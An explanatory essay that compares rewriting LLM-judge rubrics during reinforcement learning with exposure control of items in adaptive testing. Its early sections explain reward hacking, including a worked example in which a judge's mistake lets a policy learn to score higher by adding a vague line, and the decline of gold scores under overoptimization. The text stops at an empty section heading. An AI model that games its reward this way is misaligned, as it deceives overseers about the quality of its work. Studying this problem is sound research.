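# Rewriting and rotating LLM-judge rubrics to resist reward hacking, compared with item exposure control in testing

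## How rubrics train a model and how item banks supply a test

In reinforcement learning, one stage of making a language model, the model writes responses to prompts, an evaluator scores them, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. In mathematics or programming, the evaluator can be a program that compares the answer with a key or runs the code. Medical advice, research summaries and most ordinary writing have no answer key, so developers often have a second language model score responses against a written list of criteria. The model in training can learn to score higher without doing better work, which is a long-known problem.

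Testing organizations have a similar problem. Good questions are expensive to write, so testing programs reuse them many times, and examinees memorize them and pass them on. The programs respond by limiting how often each question appears and by replacing questions. Model developers could similarly change the criteria or the judge before the model learns to exploit them. Judging whether this remedy carries over requires knowing how each system produces a score.

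### One training step

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the model that scores it the *LLM judge*. The judge scores responses against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. The word comes from education. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, explains that educators use it to mean a scoring guide that sets out what to assess in an answer. Each *criterion* is one requirement with a weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *atomic* for the form that matters here, in which the judge marks only whether a response meets the criterion, not how well. A developer can change either the rubric or the judge without changing the other.

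Using a model's verdicts as the reward is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Constitutional AI*. They had a model pick the better of two responses according to principles from a short written list, trained a second model on those choices, and used the second model's scores as the reward. Rubric training has fewer steps, since the judge scores each response directly, usually against criteria written for that prompt. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria somewhere in training or data preparation, though often only in part.

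Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a clear picture of one step. Beforehand, a strong language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. During training the policy writes 16 responses to the prompt, and the judge scores every one of them. In one version of the method the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula combines the marks:

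$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps every score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not count for more than a prompt with seven. (In another version the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. It did somewhat better in their tests, but it hides what each criterion contributed.)

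The score alone does not determine the update. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the training algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response with the others written for the same prompt. If $\mu$ is the mean of the group's scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, response $i$ has the *advantage*

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The training program then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that keep each update small.

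Suppose a parent asks what to do about a toddler's fever, and the rubric has three criteria: the response lists warning signs that call for urgent care (weight 1.0), it gives the dose of medicine by body weight (0.7), and it is clearly organized (0.3). Gunjal and colleagues use these weights for criteria they label essential, important and optional. The policy writes four responses. If the judge's verdicts are all correct, the mean score is 0.41 and the standard deviation is 0.18, which gives the advantages in the fourth column below. Now suppose the judge makes one mistake and accepts the line "contact a doctor if you are worried" in Response D as a list of warning signs.

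| Response | Criteria actually met | Score | Advantage | Score with the mistake | Advantage with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | warning signs, organization | 0.65 | +1.28 | 0.65 | +0.90 |
| B | dose, organization | 0.50 | +0.47 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| C | dose | 0.35 | −0.34 | 0.35 | −1.51 |
| D | organization | 0.15 | −1.42 | 0.65 | +0.90 |

One wrong mark out of twelve gives the worst response exactly as much reinforcement as the best. It also raises the mean, so response B, whose verdicts were all correct, is discouraged instead of encouraged. If the judge makes the same mistake whenever that line appears, the policy will learn to write the line more often.

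A criterion that all four responses meet adds the same amount to every score and to the mean, so it drops out of the advantage. If all the scores are equal, the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works out this case and proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the responses succeed. Training therefore reinforces a shortcut while some responses use it and others do not. Once every response uses it, the rubric score stops reinforcing the shortcut but does nothing to discourage it.

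### Reward hacking and the fall of the gold score

*Reward hacking* means raising the training score without improving the quality it is meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing rubrics before training starts, follows Skalse and colleagues (2022) in using the term only for cases where a higher score comes with a lower true objective. The wider definition also covers a policy whose score rises while the quality of its work stays the same.

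Both definitions require a measure of quality that is separate from the training score. Researchers get one from a second evaluator, either a stronger judge or an answer key, that is never used in training. The training judge's verdict is called the *proxy score*, and the second evaluator's is called the *gold score*. The gold score is still only an estimate of true quality, though a better one than the proxy score.

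The standard measurement comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which predates rubric training. The paper studied learned reward models, networks that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one.

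The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$d$ measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Roughly, $\alpha$ represents the gain from early optimization and $\beta$ how fast further optimization reverses it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the fitted curve is back at the starting policy's score. The formula does not hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite.

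Reward models that were larger or trained on more data gave better gold scores. In a brief comparison of two policy sizes, the larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as the smaller's, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early.

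Rubric rewards show the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics. The gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

Stopping training when the gold score peaks is thus the obvious alternative to changing the criteria. But it requires monitoring the gold score, which is expensive. Yang and colleagues report that their gold judge cost twenty times as much as the training judge, so they could afford it only for periodic checks. Stopping also gives up any real improvement that further training might have brought. To do better, a refreshed rubric would have to raise the peak, or at least slow the decline when no one is monitoring the gold score.

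### Item banks and adaptive tests

In testing, an *item* is one question, and an *item bank* is the store of questions used to assemble tests. A conventional test can use its items on one occasion and then drop them. A *computerized adaptive test* chooses each item based on the answers so far and draws on the same bank repeatedly. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) lists the American licensing examinations for nurses and pharmacists as examples. Because an adaptive test includes few questions that are far too easy or too hard for the person taking it, it can be much shorter than a conventional test of the same precision.

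The test runs as a loop. The program estimates the examinee's ability, written $\theta$, from the answers so far. Before the first answer, it usually assumes average ability. After each estimate, it checks a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of items or a target precision. If the rule isn't met, the program selects another item, records the answer and estimates again.

*Item response theory* supplies the mathematics, by treating the chance of a correct answer as a function of ability. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe the widely used three-parameter curve:

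$$P(\theta) = c + \frac{1 - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The *difficulty* $b$ is the item's position on the ability scale. The *discrimination* $a$ sets how steeply the chance of success rises around that point, and so how sharply the item separates people just below it from those just above. The *guessing* parameter $c$ is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right. An examinee whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds with probability $(1 + c)/2$, which is 50% if guessing never works and 62.5% if it works one time in four. Testing programs estimate the three numbers in advance and hold them fixed during the test.

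To choose among items, the program needs a measure of how much an answer would reveal. *Item information* is that measure:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{P'(\theta)^2}{P(\theta)\,(1 - P(\theta))}$$

where $P'$ is the slope of the curve. An item is informative at abilities where a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success. Information adds up over the items of a test, and the variance of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the total. Always taking the item with the most information at the current estimate is therefore the natural rule, and it does give the smallest error.

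The rule also overuses some items and neglects others. Without guessing, the information formula reduces to $a^2 P(1 - P)$, so information depends on the square of discrimination. For an examinee with $\theta = 1$, an item with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$ matches the examinee's ability exactly but yields only 0.06 units of information. An item with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ is too easy, since the examinee has an 88% chance of answering it correctly, yet it yields 0.42 units, nearly seven times as much. The rule can therefore select a highly discriminating item even when its difficulty is a poor match, and it may never select a weakly discriminating item if more discriminating ones of similar difficulty are available.

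Starting every examinee at the same average estimate makes the concentration worse. If the rule also has no random element, everyone gets the same first item, and its *exposure rate*, the share of examinees who get it, is 100%. The second item can depend only on whether the first answer was right, so at most two items can appear in second place and at most four in third.

Han shows the result in a simulation with 2,000 examinees, 20 items each and a bank of 400. If all items had been used equally, each would have had an exposure rate of 5%. Under the maximum-information rule, more than half the bank went unused, so the rest averaged above 10%, and the most discriminating items were used most. Han calls the rule "greedy" and notes that testing programs rarely use it without some method of exposure control, which gives up a little precision to spread use across more items.

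Heavy use of an item leads to *item compromise*, which means that examinees know its content before the test. Someone who has memorized the answer gets the item right whatever their ability, so the response curve no longer describes their chance of answering correctly. The program still counts the correct answer as evidence of ability and raises its estimate. Compromised items with the highest discrimination distort the estimate most, because (again leaving guessing aside) the usual estimation method weights each answer by the item's discrimination.

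An examinee can answer a compromised item correctly without having the ability it is meant to measure, just as a model can meet a hacked criterion without producing the quality it is meant to reward.

### The comparison as a claim with four premises

The claim is that changing the criteria or the judge during training protects the training score in the same way that limiting the use of items and replacing them protects a test. It depends on four premises, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

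1. Exploitation needs repeated contact with the same criterion. No one can memorize an item before it has appeared or leaked. Training certainly supplies the contact: Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran their policy through the same 12,519 medical prompts five times, and Yang and colleagues point out that stock criteria such as "well-organized" recur across prompts. Whether exploitation *needs* the contact is less clear. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, lists a preference for longer responses among the known biases of LLM judges, and a policy that already writes at length would profit from that bias on first meeting a criterion. If the premise is right, hacking should grow with the number of times a criterion has been rewarded.

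2. Changing the criteria breaks that contact. A new wording may still reward the old behavior, just as a lightly edited item still helps the person who memorized the original. The test is whether a learned shortcut stops paying after the change.

3. Replacements do not share the old weakness. A fresh test item is safe because nobody knows it yet. A fresh criterion normally goes to the same judge, and if the trouble lies in how that judge reads (taking a vague remark for a list of warning signs, say), new criteria can fail in the same way. Changing the judge instead helps only so far as the new judge makes different mistakes. Here the evidence has to come from error rates on the replacements, measured against a stronger evaluator.

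4. Replacements measure the same quality. Testing programs calibrate new items so that scores from different sets of questions lie on one scale. A rubric normally comes with weights but with no estimates of difficulty or discrimination, so a score that rises after a rewrite may mean that the policy improved or that the criteria became easier. Separating the two takes an evaluation that stays the same throughout the run, together with some check that the new criteria still reward what the old ones were meant to reward.

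## Item exposure and the algorithms that limit it

A testing program records which examinee received which item, so it can measure contact with its items exactly. From that record, programs calculate each item's exposure rate and the *test overlap*, which is how much two examinees' tests have in common. Overlap can be very high for some pairs of examinees even when every item has a modest exposure rate.

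### Exposure rate and test overlap

If $n$ examinees take a test and $m_i$ of them receive item $i$, the item's exposure rate is $r_i = m_i / n$. Test overlap is the share of items that two examinees have in common, averaged over all pairs. The exposure rate shows how many people could have memorized an item. Overlap gives a better idea of how many questions someone taking the test tomorrow could learn from a friend who took it today.

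For tests of fixed length, overlap follows from the exposure rates, as Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*, proved. Every examinee receives $L$ items, so the counts $m_i$ add up to $nL$. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = L$$

for a bank of $N$ items. The average rate is therefore $L/N$, and the highest rate cannot be lower than the average. In Han's simulation, for example, no algorithm could have brought the highest rate below 5%. Exposure control moves contact from some items to others and leaves the total unchanged.

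For overlap, count the pairs of examinees who share each item. An item that $m_i$ people received is common to $m_i(m_i - 1)/2$ pairs. Adding these up over all items, then dividing by the number of pairs and by the test length, gives the mean overlap. With many examinees it comes to

$$T \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i^2$$

Because the rates enter as squares, heavily used items dominate the sum. If a 30-item test draws evenly on a bank of 600 items, each item has an exposure rate of 5%, the squares sum to 1.5, and the overlap is 1.5/30, or 5%. If the test draws evenly on only 100 of those items, each of the 100 has a rate of 30%, the squares sum to 9, and the overlap is 9/30, or 30%. Two examinees then share nine questions on average instead of 1.5. The average exposure rate across the bank is 5% in both cases, so it does not show the increase in overlap.

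The same formula shows why a bigger bank does little by itself to reduce overlap. Chen and colleagues cite a guideline that overlap on college admissions tests should be at most 15%. If items were selected completely at random, a bank 6.7 times the length of the test would meet this guideline. But adaptive tests do not select items at random. Chen and colleagues reanalyzed a 1998 simulation by Chang in which doubling the bank from 360 to 720 items reduced the overlap of a 30-item test only from 37% to 34%.

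A ceiling on exposure rates also limits the mean overlap between tests. The rates sum to $L$, so if none exceeds $r_{\max}$, the sum of their squares cannot exceed $r_{\max} L$. Dividing by $L$ shows that mean overlap cannot exceed $r_{\max}$. A program that keeps every item's exposure rate below 20% therefore also keeps average overlap below 20%, though some pairs of examinees may still share most of their items.

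### Sympson-Hetter

The best-known way to impose a ceiling is the method that Sympson and Hetter presented in 1985. By 2002 its descendants were the de facto standard of the industry, according to van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*. The method separates *selection*, in which the program identifies an item as the best next choice, from *administration*, in which the examinee actually sees it. Each item has a control parameter $k_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that the program administers the item once it has selected it:

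$$P(\text{administered}) = k_i \times P(\text{selected})$$

During a test, the program selects the most informative item and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is no larger than $k_i$, the examinee gets the item. Otherwise the program blocks the item for the rest of the test and repeats the draw with the next most informative item.

With a ceiling of 0.2, an item that the program selects in half of all tests needs $k_i = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. An item that it selects in 15% of tests is already under the ceiling and keeps $k_i = 1$. But these values cannot all be worked out in one pass, because blocking one item sends examinees to another. The first item is now blocked in 30% of tests. If the second item is always next in line, the program will select it in as many as 45% of tests, and it will need a parameter of about 0.44. Testing programs therefore find the values by repeated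 simulation:

1. Simulate a large number of examinees with the ability distribution that the program expects, starting with every $k_i$ at 1.
2. Count how often the program selects each item. Where the count is above the ceiling, set $k_i$ to the ceiling divided by the selection rate. Elsewhere, set it to 1.
3. Simulate again with the new values, and repeat until the highest exposure rates settle near the ceiling.

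The ceiling holds approximately. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with 360 mathematics items, a 20-item test and a ceiling of 20%, the highest observed exposure rate was 20.8%. Sympson-Hetter reduced average overlap from 26% to just under 10%. It also reduced the share of the bank that no examinee saw from 63% to 22%, because it replaced blocked items with ones that had gone unused.

That leaves more than a fifth of the bank unused, and the unused share has been larger in other banks. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the GPC Model* (Leroux and Dodd, 2016) tested two banks of items that allow partial credit. Sympson-Hetter left 27% to 28% of one bank unused and 45% to 50% of the other. The control parameter can limit how often a popular item is given, but it does not directly bring unpopular items into use.

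The loss of precision is usually small, though it varies. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Strategies for Computerized Adaptive Testing*, describe one comparison in which Sympson-Hetter was about as reliable as two other methods. In another, with partial-credit items, it controlled exposure more tightly than a simpler method but measured ability less precisely. They give more weight to the labor, because someone has to rerun the simulations if a program adds or deletes items or if the population of examinees changes much.

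### Randomesque selection

Randomization needs no simulated parameters. The earliest version, which McBride and Martin published in 1983, picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the best four, and so on down to the best two. From the fifth item onward, the program always picks the most informative item. In Chang's simulation with 360 items, this barely reduced overlap, from 37.1% to 36.4%. In a 30-item test, only the first four items are picked at random, and the other 26 are still picked for being the most informative.

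The *randomesque* method, which Kingsbury and Zara proposed in 1989, continues the random choice to the end of the test. At each step the program finds a fixed number of the most informative unused items, say six, and picks one of them at random.

If everyone starts from the same ability estimate, each of the first six candidate items is the first item for about 17% of examinees. Exposure can be higher over the rest of the test, since an item that stays among the best six for five steps in a row has a $1 - (5/6)^5$, or 60%, chance of appearing. The method makes sequences less predictable but doesn't cap any item's exposure. Georgiadou and colleagues report studies by Davis in which groups of six gave the best balance of exposure control, precision and ease of use among several methods, while groups of three failed to control exposure adequately.

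Randomesque selection used more of the bank than Sympson-Hetter in the partial-credit comparison by Leroux and Dodd, leaving 14% of one bank and 27% to 29% of the other unused. Leroux, Lopez and colleagues (2013) studied items scored simply right or wrong in *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model*. They found that randomesque selection, Sympson-Hetter and no control at all each used no more than about 52% of a large bank, while *progressive-restricted* selection used almost all of it with similar precision. Progressive-restricted methods add a random component to item selection, which is strong at first and weakens as the test goes on, and withhold any item that has reached its exposure cap. Whether exposure control leaves a large share of the bank unused therefore depends on the algorithm.

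Sampling from the whole bank can spread use even further. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (Su, Choe and Chang, 2025) gave every unused item some chance of selection, with a higher chance for items likely to narrow the ability estimate. On a 120-item personality questionnaire with a test length of 20, the ordinary maximum-information rule used only 25 distinct items across 100 simulated sessions at each ability level. Random sampling used nearly the whole bank but was slightly less accurate, mostly in short tests. However, the study counted whether an item appeared at all, which is a much easier standard to meet than keeping its exposure rate under a ceiling.

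### a-stratified selection

Chang and Ying's *a-stratified* method (1999) addresses the cause of the concentration, which is that the maximum-information rule tends to select items with high discrimination ($a$). The program sorts the bank into layers by discrimination, then draws the first part of the test from the least discriminating layer and the last part from the most discriminating one. Within a layer, it picks the item whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate, so discrimination no longer affects the choice.

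This order makes sense statistically because the ability estimate may be far off early in the test, and a highly discriminating item is informative only near its own difficulty. Ignoring guessing, an item with $a = 2$ loses 93% of its peak information when the examinee's ability is two units away from the item's difficulty, while an item with $a = 0.5$ loses only 21%. The weaker item still gives slightly less information at that distance because its peak is much lower, so the reason for using it first is to avoid wasting the highly discriminating items. The method saves those for later, when the ability estimate is more accurate.

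Suppose a bank of 400 items is split into four layers of 100, and a 20-item test takes five items from each layer. By the sum rule, the average exposure rate in every layer is 5/100, or 5%, including the layer of highly discriminating items that the maximum-information rule would overuse.

One item in a layer can still have an exposure rate of 100% even when the layer averages 5%. For instance, everyone who starts from the same estimate still gets the same first item. Georgiadou and colleagues describe more even use of the bank overall but extreme overuse of some items, especially when the bank is small for the length of the test. Programs can add a Sympson-Hetter ceiling to each layer, or balance the difficulties across layers so that weakly discriminating items are not mostly easy ones.

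Chang and Ying reported that the method was somewhat less efficient than maximum-information selection. Later evidence is mixed. In one study of partial-credit items, the method reduced overlap and used more of the bank with only a minimal loss of precision, while Davis found that it did poorly on every measure. French and Thompson found in a comparison that even the version with balanced difficulties left some items unused.

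### Control conditional on ability

An item can stay under an overall exposure ceiling and still be overexposed among examinees at either end of the ability scale. If a program gives a hard item to everyone in the most able fifth and to nobody else, the item's exposure rate is 20%, so it passes a 20% ceiling even though it is no longer secret among strong examinees. Kelly (1999), in *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security*, cites a simulation by Stocking and Lewis in which a very difficult item had an overall rate of 20% but a rate approaching 100% among the most able.

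Stocking and Lewis (1998), in *Controlling Item Exposure Conditional on Ability in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, introduced a method that applies the ceiling separately at each of several ability levels. Every item has one control parameter per level, and the program uses the parameter for the examinee's current ability estimate. The method also selects each item with one random number instead of a series of separate draws. Suppose the three best items have parameters 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The first has a 40% chance of administration. The second has half of the remaining 60%, or 30%, and the third has the last 30%. For the rest of the test, the program excludes the items it passed over.

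Chang's simulation allows a direct comparison with the methods that control only the overall rate. The test had 30 items, and Sympson-Hetter had a ceiling of 10%. The last row shows the lowest possible average overlap, which would result if every item were used equally often.

| Method | Average overlap, 360 items | Most similar pair, 360 items | Average overlap, 720 items | Most similar pair, 720 items |
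|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 37.1% | 100% | 34.0% | 100% |
| Random choice of first four items | 36.4% | 100% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Sympson-Hetter | 10.4% | 60% | 10.3% | 83% |
| Stocking-Lewis, conditional on ability | 8.9% | 33% | 5.9% | 50% |
| Perfectly even use | 8.3% | | 4.2% | |

Sympson-Hetter gained almost nothing from the extra 360 items, because it stops spreading use once the popular items reach the exposure ceiling. Conditional control did benefit, since each ability level needs its own supply of items and the larger bank could provide it.

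With Sympson-Hetter and 720 items, the average pair of simulated examinees shared about three of their 30 questions, but one pair shared 25. Conditional control reduced the largest overlap to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that the spread of overlap between pairs cannot be calculated from the exposure rates alone, so a testing program has to check it directly. *Controlling item exposure and test overlap in computerized adaptive testing* describes an extension of Sympson-Hetter that limits both the highest exposure rate and the variance of the rates, which also lowers average overlap.

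Precision suffers most at the extremes of ability, according to a comparison that Georgiadou and colleagues summarize. A bank usually has few suitable items there, so an exposure ceiling forces the program to use poor substitutes. The simulations also set the parameters by true ability, which is unknown in a real test. Stocking and Lewis later found that the method missed its targets for this reason, particularly early in the test, and that setting the parameters by estimated ability solved only part of the problem. Despite these problems, Educational Testing Service was using the method for the computerized Graduate Record Examination in early 1999, according to Kelly.

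### Random item ineligibility

Van der Linden and Veldkamp moved the random draw to before the test begins. For each examinee, the program randomly decides which items are eligible, then selects from those in the usual way. This method can set the eligibility probabilities from live counts, so it needs no simulations beforehand.

After each examinee, the program works out how often people who could have received an item did receive it. It then sets the probability of eligibility to

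$$P(\text{eligible}) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{r_{\max}}{P(\text{administered} \mid \text{eligible})}\right)$$

Suppose the ceiling on exposure is 25%. After 1,000 examinees, an item has been eligible for 500 and given to 300, so its exposure rate is 30%, which is above the ceiling. Of the 500 examinees for whom it was eligible, 60% received it, so its new probability of eligibility is 0.25/0.60, or about 42%. If the item is later selected less often when eligible, the same formula raises that probability.

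Real tests also have rules about content, and removing items could make those rules impossible to satisfy. The method therefore uses *shadow tests*. Before each question, the program assembles a complete test that includes the items already administered and meets every rule. It then administers the best unused item from that test. If no complete test exists without the ineligible items, the program restores them for that examinee, and later updates correct for the extra exposure.

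The trial used a bank of 753 items from the Law School Admission Test, a 50-item adaptive version of the test and an exposure ceiling of 25%. When questions shared a reading passage, the program controlled the exposure of the passage. Without control, 38 items and passages exceeded the ceiling, with an average rate of 70%. With control, every rate stayed under 25% except for random excesses of less than one percentage point, and the rates had settled after 1,000 simulated examinees. The loss of precision was negligible, which Van der Linden and Veldkamp attribute to the small number of added restrictions. About 17 items were ineligible per examinee, and the test already had to satisfy 433 content rules.

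In *Conditional item-exposure control in adaptive testing using item-ineligibility probabilities*, a version that sets eligibility separately by ability level brought exposure rates on the same examination below goals as low as 2.5%, but these stricter limits made ability estimates less accurate. Van der Linden and Choi (2020), in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, later made the method respond faster to the observed rates, accounted for uncertainty about the examinee's ability, and found a better way to handle cases where no valid shadow test exists.

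The ineligibility method, like Sympson-Hetter, restricts overused items. Some other items are then used more often, but this doesn't ensure that the whole bank is used.

### S2A3 and a ceiling of 1%

The most recent of these systems combines a ceiling with random selection throughout the test. In *S2A3*, Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues (2026) designed it for the Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, and tried it on two kinds of vocabulary question. Each session has 18 questions in which the examinee decides whether a word is real and nine in which the examinee fills in a missing word in a passage.

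The program computes the information $I_j$ that it expects from each unused item $j$ and then picks an item at random, with

$$P(\text{item } j) \propto w_j\, I_j^{\,\beta}$$

The weight $w_j$ plays the same role as a Sympson-Hetter parameter and is set in advance by simulation. The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly the program favors informative items. With equal weights, every item has the same chance of appearing when $\beta = 0$. When $\beta = 1$, an item with twice the information of another is twice as likely to appear, and when $\beta = 3$ it is eight times as likely. A very large $\beta$ brings back the maximum-information rule.

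The system has a second random element, which helps it learn about new items. These items enter the live test before their difficulty and discrimination have been measured well, so the program keeps a range of plausible values for each. Before every selection, it draws one set of values from that range and uses them to compute the information. This is *Thompson sampling*, a standard way of balancing the use of good options against learning about uncertain ones. Sometimes the values drawn for a new item will be high, so the item will appear in tests and collect the answers that narrow its range. Until then, it has less influence on the test result.

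Sharpnack and colleagues simulated 100,000 sessions, aiming for a maximum exposure rate of 1% across all examinees and 10% within any ability level. They note that a common standard for high-stakes tests is around 20% overall. The highest overall rates in the simulations were between 1.09% and 1.24%, slightly over the 1% target. Within ability levels, the highest rates were 5.86% to 5.98% for the missing-word items and 3.47% to 3.87% for the real-word items, well below the 10% limit.

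They then compared the system with a version that used a single best estimate of each item's difficulty and discrimination instead of random draws. When each question type was scored separately, the correlation between estimated and true ability for missing words was 0.886 with the draws and 0.889 without them. For real words, it was 0.831 with the draws and 0.830 without them. Scoring the two types together raised all the correlations, and the two versions remained just as close. The random draws therefore had almost no effect on accuracy. But both versions used the same exposure control, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost with a 1% ceiling compared with a looser one.

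A ceiling that low also requires many items. Because the items' exposure rates sum to the number of questions on the test, a nine-question test needs a bank of at least 900 items to keep each item's exposure at or below 1%, and an eighteen-question test needs at least 1,800. A bank that large is more practical for short vocabulary questions than for reading passages, which few programs could afford in such numbers.

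### Rotating, resting and retiring items

The methods described so far choose among the items in one bank, but a program can also change the bank's contents. This was the main safeguard for paper tests. Stocking (1993) explains in *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* that policies on reusing test forms and retaking the test controlled how often items appeared. Adaptive programs that test people continually have no natural moment to introduce a new form, so they rotate, rest and retire items instead.

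*Rotation* splits the bank into several pools and gives each examinee a test from only one of them. In *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002) divided 2,131 law school admission items into four pools with no items in common. To keep the pools comparable, they grouped items with nearly equal difficulty and discrimination and put one item from each group into each pool. In simulations of a 24-item test, the highest exposure rate was 100% with the undivided bank and below 30% with the four pools and no other control. The errors in the ability estimates were slightly larger with the four pools because each test was selected from fewer items.

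Most of that improvement is arithmetic. If there are four pools, an item with a 100% exposure rate in its own pool reaches only about a quarter of all examinees. Two friends who get the same pool can still have very similar tests. Separating the pools protects the test because memorizing items from one pool doesn't help an examinee whose test comes from another.

Pools can also overlap. Ariel and colleagues built sets of six and eight pools in which each popular item belonged to one pool and each unpopular item belonged to all of them. This used more of the unpopular items than separate pools had, but errors were somewhat larger because each pool had fewer of the best items. They followed a recommendation that a pool should have about 12 times as many items as the test, which limits how finely a program can divide its bank.

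*Resting* withdraws an item for a time. Parshall, Harmes and Kromrey added a version of it to a-stratified selection in *Item Exposure Control in Computer-Adaptive Testing*. Their program "freezes" any item whose exposure rate exceeds the target and releases it when the rate has dropped. According to Georgiadou and colleagues, this kept rates to their targets without an unacceptable loss of precision. The rate falls during a rest because new examinees keep arriving and none of them receives the item. However, people who have already seen the item may still remember it, and any written copies remain, so the item may still be compromised when it returns.

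*Retirement* removes the item for good. Stocking (1988) noted in *Some Considerations in Maintaining Adaptive Test Item Pools* that overused items in adaptive tests may need replacement. For this decision, the number of people who have seen an item matters more than the rate. In a program with a million examinees, an exposure rate of only 1% means that 10,000 people have seen the item. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest replacing items once their exposures reach a set number. Their method makes this easy because the eligibility probabilities adjust automatically to the new bank. They also suggest lower ceilings for items that are easy to memorize and for places where theft is more likely.

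A limit on exposures determines how many new items a program needs. If $M$ people a year take a test of $L$ items, the program makes $ML$ item administrations. If it retires each item after $C$ of them, then in the long run it has to replace

$$\frac{ML}{C}$$

items a year. With 100,000 examinees, 30 items each and a limit of 5,000 exposures, that is 600 new items a year. Neither the size of the bank nor the exposure-control algorithm appears in the formula. Exposure control changes how long each item lasts. An item that everyone receives reaches the limit after 5,000 examinees, one with a 20% rate after 25,000, and one with a 5% rate after 100,000. Spreading the use delays retirement for the popular items and hastens it for the rest, but the program eventually has to write just as many. It can reduce that number only by testing fewer people, shortening the test or accepting more exposures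 per item.

Each replacement also has to be calibrated before it can count fully toward a score, so a high replacement rate requires a steady production system. Way, Swanson and colleagues (2001), in *Refining a System for Computerized Adaptive Testing Pool Creation*, describe one that Educational Testing Service used to create new pools for several large programs. Items can also leave a pool for reasons other than security. In Sharpnack and colleagues' system, an item that discriminates poorly gradually stops appearing, without anyone formally retiring it.

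The limit $C$ is the hardest number in the formula to justify. It depends on how many times an item can be shown before enough examinees know it to distort scores, which in turn depends on how well people remember questions and how widely they share them. The simulations above cannot be used to set $C$, because every simulated examinee answered from ability alone.

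## What happened when test items leaked

Real examinees, unlike simulated ones, tell one another the questions. The best-known cases concern the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for American graduate schools. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version in November 1993 and suspended it for a week in December 1994, after a coaching company had memorized much of the item pool. In 2002, ETS withdrew the computer test from China, Taiwan and South Korea because examinees there were posting questions still in use online.

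### Exposure, compromise and practice

Exposure-control algorithms limit only how many people receive an item. One person can still compromise it by writing it down and posting it publicly. An item can also be seen by a thousand people without being compromised if none of them remembers anything useful.

A rise in scores doesn't prove that items leaked, because people usually do better the second time they take a test. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* gives three reasons. Practice may improve the ability being tested, examinees may learn tricks for that type of test, such as eliminating wrong options, and anxiety or confusion about the rules may fade. All of these should help with new items as well as old ones, whereas knowing an item in advance helps only with that item. The clearest check is to compare how the same people do on items that may have leaked and on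 new items of known difficulty.

*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reports that several studies found disclosed items become easier and distinguish less well between stronger and weaker test takers when a testing program reuses them. Answers to these items also become more closely related than ability alone would explain, because someone who has studied a leaked list tends to get everything on it right.

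### Kaplan and the computerized GRE in 1994

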